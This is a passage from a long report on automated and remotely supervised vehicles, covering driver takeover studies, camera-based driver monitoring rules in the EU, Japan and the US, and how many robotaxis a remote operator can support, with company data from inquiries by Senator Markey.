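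Kusch and Frank propose a more general rule, a traffic-light scheme for employers. Tasks are red if they require people to hold something or to look at the task so much that they can't watch the road. Mentally demanding tasks are amber, and no tasks are green. They explain that finding no significant harm doesn't prove a task harmless, and that researchers would have to design tests specifically to show that takeovers are as good with the task as without it. This is statistically sound, but even sitting and doing nothing might fail such a test, given how sleepy people become.

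The evidence better supports restricting which devices drivers use than restricting what they do on them. Regulation 157, as Kusch and Frank describe it, permits other activities only on the car's own displays, which switch off at a takeover request. That would have stopped both the film and the Tetris music, and the driver has no device to put down. The rule allows a driver to write an e-mail on a built-in screen but not the same e-mail on a laptop. It is weakest when the car doesn't announce a failure. German law requires drivers to resume control without a request when circumstances make it necessary, and where drivers might have to do that, Kusch and Frank don't support permitting more activities than the law now does.

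### What the working time is worth

A car that interrupts often gives back much less time than it seems to. Suppose it drives for T minutes between takeovers, the driver then steers for D minutes, and she loses another L minutes of work each time while she checks that the car is coping and finds her place. The share of the journey in which she gets work done is

(T − L)/(T + D)

In both of these examples, D is 2 minutes. If the car drives for 10 minutes at a time and she loses half a minute on each return, she can work for 79 percent of the journey. If it drives for only 3 minutes at a time and she loses a minute and a half, because it keeps interrupting her in mid-sentence, the share is 30 percent. On a 50-minute daily commute, she would have 40 minutes of work in the first case and 15 in the second. These numbers are illustrative, and they would be lower if part of the route didn't suit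 the automation.

Early notice helps more when takeovers are frequent. In the second case she takes over ten times a day, so if reaching a breakpoint each time saved her a minute of rereading, she would save ten minutes a day. She loses little work time during the notice period because she uses it to finish what she was doing.

Some people will gain nothing from being able to work in an automated car. Of the 76 people who came to Kusch and Frank's simulator, all selected for good health, three felt too sick to continue after the practice drive and one was too frightened to switch the automation on. Kusch and Frank cite an estimate that at least half of all people may be prone to motion sickness.

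The effect on safety is harder to express in minutes. The experiments measure reductions in safety margins, such as 1.09 seconds less before a collision, not how many more crashes there would be on real roads. But safety and productivity conflict less than one might expect. Fewer takeovers would let people get more work done and give them fewer chances to handle a takeover badly, and longer notice helps with both. The conflict is sharpest over laptops and phones, which many people would find the most convenient tools for work but which are the worst things to be holding when the car needs a driver.

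Employers could make that conflict worse. Kusch and Frank expect them to judge staff by the quality or amount of work done on the road rather than by how they drive, and drivers may then treat the work as their main task. In the catering experiment, people could earn money for a correct route but not for checking a mirror.

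## Cameras that check the driver's attention

Drivers are poor judges of how well they are watching the road, and paid work gives them a reason to watch it less. Many cars therefore have a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to estimate whether the driver is attentive, distracted or drowsy. Newer systems use a camera aimed at the driver's face. In the European Union, every new car must now warn a driver who looks down for too long.

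### From a glance to a warning

Suppose a driver on a motorway looks down at a phone in her lap. A small infrared camera near the dashboard screen films her face day and night, using light she can't see. Software locates her head and eyes in the picture, calculates the direction of her gaze, and compares it with a map of the cabin divided into zones such as the windscreen, the instruments and her lap. When her gaze enters a zone that counts as distraction, a timer starts. If she is still looking there when it runs out, the car displays a message and sounds a chime or vibrates the seat. If she doesn't look up, the warnings become more insistent, and some cars with assisted driving eventually slow to a stop and keep the assistance switched off for the rest of the trip.

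Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025) describe one such system in *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. When a driver is distracted, DriverFocus beeps three times and displays a reminder to look at the road. It gives no distraction warnings while the turn signal is on or the car is reversing, because drivers then have good reason to look sideways, and it may warn sooner if there is an obstacle ahead. It judges drowsiness by how long the driver's eyes close and what share of the time they are closed. A slightly drowsy driver hears one beep, a drowsier one hears five, and one whose eyes stay shut hears continual beeping until they open.

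An older method, which needs no camera, uses a sensor that measures the turning force on the steering wheel. It detects the driver's hands but not where she is looking. She can pass the check while reading her phone with one hand hanging from the wheel, or fail it while watching the road with a light grip. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that in Teslas with only this kind of sensor, about half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

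*Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), by the American motoring organisation AAA, compared the two methods on a Californian toll road. Researchers took their hands off the wheel and stared at a mark low in the cabin until the car alerted them, while a colleague watched the road. A Cadillac and a Subaru with cameras alerted them about 50 seconds sooner than a Hyundai and a Tesla that monitored the steering wheel. Autoblog (2022) gives the averages as under 10 seconds for the cars with cameras and nearly a minute for the others. At the test speed of 63 mph (101 km/h), the cars with cameras travelled less than 300 metres before the alert, and the others about 1.6 km.

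AAA also found that the share of time drivers were engaged was about five times as high in the cars with cameras. This is weak evidence about real drivers, because the testers always looked up for about 5 seconds after an alert and then looked away again. The figure therefore mostly reflects how often each car alerted them. When the testers tried to fool the systems, they were able to simulate inattention for more than 2 minutes in the cars with cameras and more than 5 minutes in the others. The cars were 2020 and 2021 models, so the exact times are probably out of date. The Tesla already had a cabin camera but did not use it to monitor the driver.

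### What EU law requires

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) on distraction warnings has applied to new types of vehicle since 7 July 2024 and to all new cars, vans, lorries and buses since 7 July 2026. The Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require the vehicle to warn a driver who has looked at the lower part of the cabin for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at 20 to 50 km/h. In conditions that the manufacturer has declared difficult for the system, the warning may come up to 1.5 seconds later.

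| Speed | Time before the warning | Distance travelled | Distance in difficult conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6 seconds | 33 m | 42 m |
| 49 km/h | 6 seconds | 82 m | 102 m |
| 50 km/h | 3.5 seconds | 49 m | 69 m |
| 100 km/h | 3.5 seconds | 97 m | 139 m |
| 130 km/h | 3.5 seconds | 126 m | 181 m |

The time allowed before a warning drops abruptly at 50 km/h, so a car at 49 km/h travels as far before a warning as a car at 84 km/h.

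The lower part of the cabin means anything more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level. It excludes the windows, a 10-degree margin around them, and anything more than 55 degrees to the driver's left or right, though manufacturers may choose to include some of these excluded areas. The rule therefore requires warnings only for looking down. A driver who turns to a child in the back seat, or looks at a phone mounted high on the dashboard just under the windscreen, need not get one.

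A driver can also avoid a warning by repeatedly looking down for short periods. The manufacturer decides how long a driver must look up to reset the timer, and the minimum is 50 milliseconds. A driver who keeps looking down for 3 seconds and up for 1 may therefore spend three quarters of her time on her phone without a warning. Even the 3.5-second limit is generous. Cox and colleagues cite research by Klauer and colleagues (2006) in which scanning to the side helped prevent crashes only if the driver looked back at the road ahead within 2 seconds.

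The Commission says it set the requirements at an attainable level because drivers vary widely and the technology is still immature. It is due to adopt further requirements by July 2027, on matters such as intermittent looks and cognitive distraction.

Under the present rule, a warning 3.5 seconds into the Uber operator's last look down before the Tempe crash would have left her 2.5 seconds before the impact, and she would have needed part of that time to understand the scene. Warnings during her long looks earlier in the trip might have helped more.

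The official test is not very demanding. It needs only one test driver, who by default has no glasses, hat, mask or beard. The driver looks at points such as the lap, the gear lever and the glove box. If the car misses a look, testers can repeat it twice, and the car fails only if it misses both repeats. Manufacturers must separately provide evidence that the system works for a representative range of drivers. The rule requires them to minimise false alarms but sets no maximum.

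### Japan and the United States

Japan plans to use the same time limits. *ドライバーモニタリングシステムについて* (2026), a paper on driver monitoring from the transport ministry (MLIT), gives September 2031 as the starting date for new models and September 2033 for models already in production. Jiji Press' *Japan to Require In-Car Systems That Detect Distracted, Drowsy Drivers* reports that the requirement will cover imported vehicles and that the systems must also detect drivers who fall asleep while driving at 70 to 130 km/h.

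The Japanese plan follows two UN regulations from March 2026, one on drowsiness and one on distraction. The UN modelled the distraction regulation on the EU rule, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026). The Japanese ministry notes that talks on strengthening the UN regulations are continuing. Until those talks produce a revision, manufacturers will be able to meet either the UN rules or a Japanese alternative. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UN working group did not expect to begin preparing further work on distraction warnings before mid-2027, when the EU's own next stage is due.

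The United States relies on ratings and recalls. To get a good safeguards rating from the IIHS, an assisted-driving system must have a robust way to detect wandering attention, according to IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025). The federal safety regulator's recall of Tesla's Autopilot led to a software update with more warnings. But CarExpert's *Study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction* reports that the regulator later found drivers had to opt in to some of the changes and could reverse them. Most camera systems in American cars work only while assisted driving is on, although people also get distracted and drowsy when they drive themselves.

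### Looking at the road and being ready

Level 3 allows a driver to read e-mail for half an hour, but a car that applied the 3.5-second limit would interrupt her constantly. The EU rule avoids this by letting the distraction warning switch itself off when another system does all the driving and has "appropriate" driver monitoring of its own. The warning may also switch itself off when an assisted-driving system with its own monitoring is on. The time limits therefore matter most to people who are driving without these systems. The annexes don't define what monitoring is appropriate for people who are using them.

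At Level 3, the car needs to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over well at any moment. Gaze is a poor measure of this. A driver reading on the car's built-in screen, upright and wide awake, might take over in 3 seconds, while one facing the road half asleep might take much longer. A camera can still detect the clearest problems, such as closed eyes or an empty seat, and UN Regulation 157 requires the car to check that the driver is able to respond. The camera could also check for a phone or laptop in the driver's hands, since handheld devices delay takeovers most.

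At Level 2, too, a driver can look at the road while thinking about a difficult meeting. But a driver looking at her lap can't see the lorry ahead, whatever she is thinking about. A gaze monitor is therefore much better at showing that a driver is inattentive than that she is attentive, and it is useful even if it can only do the first.

Some researchers are trying to use bodily signals to measure whether a driver is ready to take over. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had people take control of a semi-automated car in a simulator when they encountered a pedestrian or a crash scene. Beforehand, the drivers had no other task, held a conversation, or did a task that loaded their working memory. The researchers recorded skin conductance, which rises when people sweat under stress, and heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats. They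 also shone near-infrared light through the forehead to measure changes in blood oxygen, a sign of brain activity.

The hazard affected how drivers handled the car during takeovers more than the task did. Drivers made longer and more variable manoeuvres when the hazard was a pedestrian, and faster and steadier ones at a crash scene. Their bodily signals did not vary consistently with the task. A car that measured only the driver's state would therefore miss much of what determines how a takeover goes, and would need to combine that measurement with what is happening on the road.

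A longer manoeuvre isn't necessarily worse, since a walking person may require more care than a stationary wreck. Neither task required the drivers to look away from the road, so the experiment doesn't show that typing an e-mail matters less than the hazard. The equipment is also an obstacle, because most of these sensors have to touch the driver's skin or forehead, while a camera requires nothing from her.

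### Do warnings change what drivers do?

In the Tesla study, researchers from the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology observed 14 people who had never used assisted driving. Each drove a 2020 Model 3 for a month. Together they covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every 3 miles (5 km).

From the first week to the fourth, the number of initial reminders per mile rose by 26 percent, while the number that escalated fell by 64 percent. By the fourth week, a reminder was about 71 percent less likely to escalate. The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time without becoming more attentive. Around the time of each warning, they looked away from the road, took both hands off the wheel and did things other than driving more often than before. The group was small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 times that Autopilot went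 through the whole sequence of warnings and locked the driver out.

A camera check is harder to pass than a steering sensor check, because the driver has to look up. But she could learn to look up just before the alert is due, as the Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel. Looking at the road for half a second every 3 seconds would prevent the alert. That is better than a nudge, but it may not be enough to follow the traffic.

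Improved reminders didn't clearly help in Volvos either. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) studied three groups of drivers, 29 people in all according to the IIHS. Each driver had a car for four weeks, and the car received updates between groups. The first two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, the only one with updated attention reminders, did not, but its members were distracted for more than 30 percent of the time they used the system. The researchers recruited only frequent highway drivers for that group, so the reminders may not explain the difference.

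There is even less evidence on crashes. HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025), from the IIHS's sister organisation, compared insurance claims for cars with different sets of safety features. Cars with automatic braking, lane keeping and several related features had 16 percent fewer collision claims than cars without them, and 30 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Cars that also had Mazda's Driver Attention Alert did no better, with 13 percent fewer collision claims and 23 percent fewer property damage claims.

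This result reveals little about cameras that film the driver, which nobody has yet shown to prevent crashes. Mazda's alert instead infers tiredness from the camera that faces the road and from other vehicle data, then suggests a rest. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) notes that the alert may have come on too rarely to affect insurance claims, because it starts only after about 20 minutes at 41 to 86 mph (65 to 140 km/h). HLDI's claims data also don't record the type of road, according to the IIHS, so the many low-speed bumps could hide a benefit on motorways.

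### False alarms and the off switch

Drivers who find a system annoying can switch it off and lose its protection. Cox and colleagues surveyed 3,475 American owners of Subarus with DriverFocus. Of these, 87 percent said they drove with it on most or all of the time, and 70 percent wanted it again. Among those who used it at least occasionally, 64 percent agreed that it encouraged them to drive more safely, and 19 percent believed that an alert had helped them avoid a crash, though they can't know what would have happened without it.

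These owners may be unusually favourable. Only 1.7 percent of the 200,000 people whom Subaru invited completed the survey, and 69 percent of them were over 60. Older people are less likely to drive while distracted, so they probably get fewer alerts. Subaru also helped the IIHS design the questions.

Many owners reported false alarms. Of those who had received a distraction alert, 43 percent said they had not been distracted on most or all occasions. But 37 percent of those who reported false alarms said they had been looking at or adjusting the navigation, radio or climate controls, which does take the eyes off the road. Fifty-two percent said they had been changing lanes, and many of these drivers had probably not used the turn signal.

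Drowsiness alerts are more likely to be wrong than distraction alerts because drowsiness is rarer. Dingus and colleagues (2016, cited by Cox and colleagues) found visible drowsiness in less than 2 percent of the ordinary driving they sampled and visible distraction in nearly 52 percent. Suppose a system detects 90 percent of real cases and gives false alarms in 5 percent of other cases. Its distraction alerts would be right 95 percent of the time, but its drowsiness alerts only 27 percent. In the Subaru survey, 81 percent of the people who had received a drowsiness alert had received at least one when they did not feel drowsy. Yet 12 percent had received one when they were about to fall asleep, and for them the alerts were probably worth a few unnecessary beeps.

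Only 4 percent of owners with a driver profile had set it to keep monitoring off, mostly because they found the alerts too frequent or annoying. Cox and colleagues suspect that these owners would benefit most from monitoring, since distracted drivers get more alerts. They suggest starting with a vibration and adding sound only if the distraction continues, and explaining to buyers which behaviour triggers an alert. The EU rule also lets drivers turn the warnings off, but the warnings must come back on each time the car starts. A Subaru, by contrast, can recognise the driver's face and keep monitoring off on every trip.

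### Who can use the pictures?

A camera that detects when a driver looks at her phone could also report it to her employer. In the Subaru survey, only 8 percent of the 133 people who explained why they had switched the system off mentioned privacy. But they were private owners, so no employer would discipline them for what the camera recorded.

The EU rule bars the warning system from identifying the driver by her face or other biometric data. The system may continuously record and retain only the data it needs to function, and it must work as a closed loop. Any processing of personal data must also comply with EU data protection law. These limits show that a car can warn a driver without reporting on her, but they apply only to the warning system. If a company installs a second camera for its own purposes, drivers have to rely on general privacy and employment law.

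Uber's neglect of its recordings before the Tempe crash showed that employers sometimes have a good reason to look at the footage. A safety driver's whole job is to watch the road, so footage of her gaze shows whether she is doing it. But if a sales representative does paperwork in a Level 3 car, the same footage would show how long she looked at her screen, and a manager who wanted more paperwork could hold the time she spent watching the road against her.

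## Supervising vehicles from a remote desk

A driverless taxi has no driver for a camera to monitor, but people still supervise it, usually from a control centre that may be hundreds of kilometres away. Like a driver answering e-mail at Level 3, these supervisors have to make sense of a street they weren't watching a moment ago, but they see it only on screens, and each may support many vehicles.

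### Monitoring, assistance and driving

Suppose a driverless taxi stops behind a removal van that blocks its lane. In remote monitoring, an operator notices that the car has been stopped for a minute and decides whether it needs help. In remote assistance, she looks at its camera images and suggests a path around the van, which the car drives by itself when the way is clear. In remote driving, she steers it around the van herself.

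| Role | What the operator sees | What she decides | What she controls | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring | Pictures and status messages, often from several vehicles | Whether a vehicle needs help | Nothing; she passes the vehicle to a colleague | Seconds to minutes, if the vehicle has stopped safely |
| Remote assistance | One vehicle's surroundings and its proposed plan | Whether to approve the plan or suggest another | The advice, but not the steering or brakes | Seconds to minutes, while the vehicle waits or drives on |
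| Remote driving | Live pictures of the road around one vehicle | Every manoeuvre | Steering, speed and braking | Fractions of a second while the vehicle moves |

In February 2026, the American senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote operators. The replies from Aurora (2026) and the other six show that nearly all of this work is assistance. Only Tesla lets operators drive its cars, and only as a last resort, from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

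All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) questions this, citing an incident examined by federal investigators in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from an operator and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. A car can reject a suggested path because a cyclist is in the way. But it often requests help because it can't interpret the scene, and then it has little basis for rejecting an operator's wrong interpretation.

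### What distance removes

A driver inside a car feels it brake and tilt, hears a siren before she sees the ambulance, and notices movement at the edge of her vision. *Understanding teleoperation* (Nick, Damm and colleagues, 2025), drawing on earlier research by Tener and Lanir, reports that a remote operator can't feel acceleration, slopes or the resistance of the wheel. She may also hear nothing from the street, and she judges depth from a flat picture that may be blurred or jerky.

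Engineers can restore some of the sights and sounds that remote operators miss. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, gives its operators sound as well as pictures. Extra cameras can cover the sides of the vehicle, but the operator still has to look at the right screen, whereas movement beside a car automatically draws the eye of a driver inside it.

The delay in the data link is harder to remove. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, companies' average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. At Motional, another robotaxi company, information took about 300 milliseconds to reach the operator and 80 milliseconds to return. If an operator with that link drove a car at 50 km/h and reacted instantly, the car would still travel 5.3 metres before it responded. At Tesla's limit of 16 km/h, it would travel 1.7 metres.

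The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a delay limit for remote assistance. It criticises Waymo for using operators in the Philippines, whose median one-way delay is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for those in the United States. But Waymo's operators only give advice and take seconds to answer, so an extra tenth of a second makes little difference, though it would matter if they were steering.

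A larger loss in remote assistance is that the operator may know nothing about the vehicle until it asks for help. How long she needs to catch up depends on the problem, as three scenarios from Nick and colleagues illustrate. A freight train reports that a track switch is in the wrong position, and the operator checks a fixed camera and changes it. A hospital robot finds a corridor blocked, and she sends it another way. A shuttle bus stops at a junction because it can't interpret the scene. Unlike in the first two cases, the operator gets no explanation, so she has to find out what is wrong, watch the other traffic and drive the bus across with passengers on board. The scenarios are part of a framework that the researchers have not yet tested in experiments.

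### A reading task in Sunderland

In *Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles*, Li and colleagues (2024) at Newcastle University measured what happens when a remote driver isn't watching. They used a 40-tonne electric lorry that carried goods between the logistics company Vantec and the Nissan factory in Sunderland. The lorry drove itself, with a safety driver on board, on private roads with traffic lights, roundabouts and other road users.

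At some points on the route, the lorry signalled the remote driver to make a "go" or "no go" decision. At others, it reached the limits of its automation, stopped and signalled the remote driver to drive it over a 5G link. Each remote driver worked under two conditions, one in which they watched the screens continuously and one in which they read from a handheld tablet until the lorry signalled. In both, they kept their hands off the wheel and wore a headset that connected them to the safety driver and glasses that recorded where they looked.

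| Mean time from the request | While monitoring | While reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the first movement or spoken response | 2.916 s | 8.225 s | 5.309 s |
| To the decision, or the start of remote driving | 6.111 s | 10.343 s | 4.232 s |

Reading delayed the first response more than it delayed the decision. After they began to respond, people who had been reading took 2.1 seconds to decide, while people who had been monitoring took 3.2 seconds. The readers may have studied the screens before responding, or they may have decided with less information. The study didn't measure whether the decisions were good.

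The 5.3-second delay is about four times the 1.33 seconds that a handheld device added in the pooled studies of drivers in cars. It may be longer partly because the lorry stopped before it handed over control, so the remote drivers had no need to hurry. The researchers point out that the drivers also had to put down the tablet.

The paper acknowledges that few trained remote drivers were available but does not state how many took part. It also calls the delays significant without reporting a statistical test. The delay is therefore a useful early measurement from a real vehicle, but a poor basis for predicting how long another operator would take.

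The eye-tracking results are even weaker. People who were monitoring looked mostly at the road ahead, and those who were reading divided their gaze between the tablet and the screens. Participants kept their eyes on one spot longest when they drove the lorry remotely. The researchers interpret this as a sign of higher mental workload, but it could also be because steering requires looking at the road.

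Li and colleagues warn that such delays could be dangerous in an emergency, but the lorry in their study had already stopped, so 5 extra seconds would keep the road blocked for that much longer. A lorry that needed help while travelling at 50 km/h would cover another 74 metres during the delay. The result is a good argument for vehicles that can stop safely before they request help.

This is also relevant to operators who never use a tablet. According to Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers' reaction time* (2024), the project expects one remote driver to oversee several lorries. Helping one lorry would distract the driver from the others.

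### Watching several vehicles at once

Some studies of operators' workplaces mainly test whether people like the desk. Kettwich and colleagues (2021), whose work the Newcastle paper describes, had 13 people from German public transport control centres try a prototype with video, a map, a screen for disturbances and a touchscreen. The participants' feedback was largely positive, but liking a layout doesn't show how many vehicles a person could handle with it.

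Estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise range from 2 to 12, partly because earlier experiments mixed watching vehicles with helping them. Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, tested only watching. At Coventry University, 24 people watched simulated fleets of 3, 5, 7 and 9 vehicles for 15 minutes each. When a vehicle seemed stuck, they assigned it to an imaginary colleague.

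Participants had the best situation awareness with five vehicles and monitored best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to call for help when a vehicle didn't need it. According to the paper's abstract, people could handle short surges of up to nine vehicles without a significant loss of performance. But Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports that performance dropped considerably at nine. It also gives an average response time of 13 seconds, which would be far too long for a moving vehicle in trouble.

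These numbers depend on how often vehicles run into situations that might call for help. Each vehicle did so about every 10 minutes, so a person watching nine vehicles had a new situation roughly every 67 seconds. A more capable fleet would produce far fewer, and the person watching it might become bored instead of overloaded. A 15-minute session is also too short to show how well anyone watches by the end of a shift.

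Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, used the same experiment to study a visual alert. Each vehicle's video had a coloured border, a text message giving the reason for any stop, and a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stopped. A green border meant that the vehicle was moving. After 10 seconds without movement, the border normally turned amber, meaning that the stop was probably temporary. A red border meant that the vehicle might be stuck permanently.

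The researchers left out the amber alert in the last event for one vehicle in each session. People intervened more often without it, both when a vehicle might need help and when it clearly didn't, although the researchers had expected them to overlook more vehicles that needed help. The alert therefore prevented unnecessary interventions, but also some that the researchers wanted.

The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely operators were to intervene, with a correlation of 0.83. More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, when the operator couldn't see what was taking so long. Bogg and Birrell attribute this to action bias, a preference for acting over waiting, and to the discomfort of leaving a situation unresolved. They suggest that the alert reassured operators that the vehicle had detected that it was stopped.

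A simpler explanation is that people had learned to expect amber after 10 seconds, so a stopped vehicle whose border hadn't changed may have looked faulty. Intervening would then be sensible. The experiment shows what happens when an expected alert is missing, which isn't quite the same as comparing a desk that has alerts with one that doesn't.

The text messages probably mattered more than the colours. People responded 92 percent of the time when a vehicle requested help, and left it alone 94 percent of the time when it didn't. The paper recommends sending a reassuring message when a vehicle is handling the situation and no message when it is uncertain. This could be dangerous on a real network, because a missing message might also mean that the connection has failed.

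### How many vehicles can one person support?

An operator who only answers requests doesn't have to watch every vehicle, so she can support more of them. How many she can support depends on how long the vehicles can wait for help. If each of 20 vehicles requests help once an hour, and each request takes her an average of two minutes, she has 40 minutes of work an hour and is busy 67 percent of the time. Vehicles can still have to wait, because requests arrive at irregular intervals and some come while she is handling another.

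The simplest model of a queue with one server shows the effect. If λ is the number of requests an hour and μ is the number she could handle in an hour of continuous work, then

share of time busy = λ/μ

mean wait = (λ/μ)/(μ − λ)

With 20 vehicles, 20 requests arrive an hour and the supervisor can handle 30 an hour. The mean wait before she starts on a request is 4 minutes. With ten vehicles, it is 1 minute.

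| Vehicles | Operator busy | Mean wait | Requests that wait more than 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 1 minute | 1% |
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes | 4% |
| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes | 13% |
| 25 | 83% | 10 minutes | 36% |
| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes | 82% |

With 30 vehicles, she would have 60 minutes of work an hour and the queue would grow without limit.

The model assumes that requests arrive at random, independently of each other and at a steady rate, and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, with most short and a few long. If every request took exactly two minutes, the waits would be half as long. The model is optimistic in assuming that the operator takes requests in order, never has a break and loses no time switching from one street to another.

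In another respect it is too pessimistic, because it lets vehicles that are already waiting make further requests. If each vehicle instead requests help after an average of an hour's driving, and can't ask again while it waits, the mean wait drops to about 2.5 minutes with 20 vehicles and about 46 seconds with ten.

A 4-minute wait for assistance may be acceptable if the vehicle has stopped somewhere safe, but not if it is standing on a level crossing or blocking an ambulance. The operator therefore needs a way to take urgent requests first. *FleetAgent* (2026) describes software intended to identify the vehicles that are likely to need the operator's help.

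The average wait hardly matters for remote driving. Even with one operator for ten vehicles, a third of requests would arrive while the operator was busy, and a vehicle moving at 50 km/h covers 14 metres each second it waits. A vehicle that could need a remote driver at any moment, without being able to stop first, needs a driver who is doing nothing else.

### Pools of operators and the San Francisco blackout

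Companies can shorten the wait, without hiring more people per vehicle, by letting operators share requests. If two operators share 40 vehicles, each still has 20 vehicles' worth of work, but the mean wait in the simple model drops from 4 minutes to 1.6. If ten operators share 200 vehicles, the mean wait drops to about 6 seconds, because somebody is usually free.

Waymo's operators answer a request, usually within seconds, and then return to a common pool. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 operators on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles (Waymo, 2026). That is about one operator for every 43 vehicles, though some vehicles will have been parked or charging, and Waymo does not publish the ratio for vehicles in use.

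No company would tell Markey how often its operators help, but Waymo's other figures put an upper limit on the time they could spend helping. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars make more than 400,000 trips in that time. Even if the operators were never idle, they could spend at most about 1 minute 46 seconds on the average trip, so they are not secretly driving the cars. These figures can't be used to estimate how many trips would have failed without the operators.

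Sharing operators among vehicles works only if the vehicles don't all need help at once. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, groups of Waymo cars stood still at junctions. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that a surge in requests had overwhelmed the remote assistance system. If 1,000 cars each asked for two minutes of help at once, 70 operators would need 29 minutes to answer them all. Zoox monitors how busy its operators are and can take robotaxis out of service or activate more staff, but a sudden power cut leaves little time to do either.

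### Which jobs should be done remotely?

The case for scaling up is mostly economic. A safety driver in every vehicle costs as much as an ordinary driver, while a pooled operator costs a small fraction of that per vehicle. Companies also expect vehicles to need less help as they improve. Waymo says its cars make fewer requests per mile than before. At Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by 2026. This drop in share doesn't show that the total number of interactions fell by as much, and the remaining requests may be the harder ones, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

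In *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review of the research, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) argue against treating a remote operator as a cheaper safety driver. Some commercial plans have one person supervising more than 30 vehicles. The researchers contend that delay, unreliable connections and divided attention make it harder for operators to understand a situation and intervene in time. They want companies and regulators to consider which remote roles are appropriate for people, and to limit or avoid the others, even where the technology works.

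The objection is strongest against remote driving in moving traffic, where the operator has poor information and no time. It is also strong against watching 30 vehicles continuously, since people in the Coventry experiment did best with five to seven. It is weaker against assistance, where 30 vehicles per operator could be reasonable in a large pool if requests are short and rare and the vehicles can stop safely by themselves. A ratio of operators to vehicles therefore means little unless the company also says what the operators do.

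### Shifts, breaks and phones

The replies to Markey give an unusually detailed picture of this work in early 2026. Four companies described their hours or shifts.

| Company | Where operators work | Hours | Measures against fatigue and distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week | Limits on personal devices and conversation; operators leave the desk during breaks |
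| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | Just under 7 hours of active work | A 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked; phones out of reach; no general web browsing |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | About 7.5 hours of active work | Two 15-minute breaks and lunch; software that detects inattention |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Typically 9-hour shifts | No personal devices on the operations floor; operators can log out when tired |

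Working hours differ widely between these similar-sounding jobs. After the Tempe crash, Uber limited its safety drivers to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, while Aurora's operators work for 12 hours with breaks. Answering occasional requests may be less tiring than watching a road continuously, but none of the companies gave evidence that its hours are safe. May Mobility's frequent breaks are the most cautious arrangement of the four.

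The bans on phones fit the Newcastle results, although that study looked at reading on a tablet and at remote drivers who might have to steer. The bans also fit earlier research by the same team, in which people who might use such vehicles expected remote drivers to avoid multitasking and preferred a driver dedicated to the job.

### Monitoring the operator

Employers could monitor remote operators with the same kind of camera that monitors drivers. SAFER's *Final Report* (2025) describes REMOSAFE, a preliminary study by a Swedish traffic safety centre that examined this idea in four workshops. The study concluded that companies could adapt driver monitoring systems to detect fatigue and distraction at a remote desk, and could use the data to improve the workplace or help settle liability after an incident.

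But the systems can't tell harmful behaviour from helpful behaviour. An operator who stands up, stretches or talks to a colleague may be trying to stay alert, but a camera designed for drivers could record this as distraction. Operators also have good reason to look at several screens, while a driver has one road to watch. The Swedish study gathered opinions and did not test a system, so it is still unknown whether such monitoring would improve performance.

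Employers already have other records. May Mobility records its operators' screens throughout their shifts, and Waymo logs every interaction and measures how correctly and quickly agents respond. Measuring speed could encourage agents to answer hastily, particularly when a vehicle has stopped safely and can wait for a better answer.

### Rules for the workplace, and working from home

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, so companies largely decide on breaks, screens and staffing themselves. California's vehicle regulator sets training requirements, which Zoox says it meets. An industry group has published voluntary guidance, and Waymo had an outside body audit its programme against that guidance in 2025.

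Elsewhere, official proposals have focused on who is responsible. In 2023, the Law Commission, which advises the British government on law reform, recommended a new regulatory regime for remote driving and a ban on doing it from overseas, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The commission's *RD Analysis of the Issues Paper for 20 02 23* (2023) found that the people and organisations it consulted broadly supported the ban and licensing for the companies involved. A ban on remote driving would not by itself cover the kind of advice that Waymo's staff in the Philippines give. A proposal from Australia's National Transport Commission (NTC) would require companies to ensure that remote operation is as safe as reasonably practicable, and would give remote operators their own safety duty.

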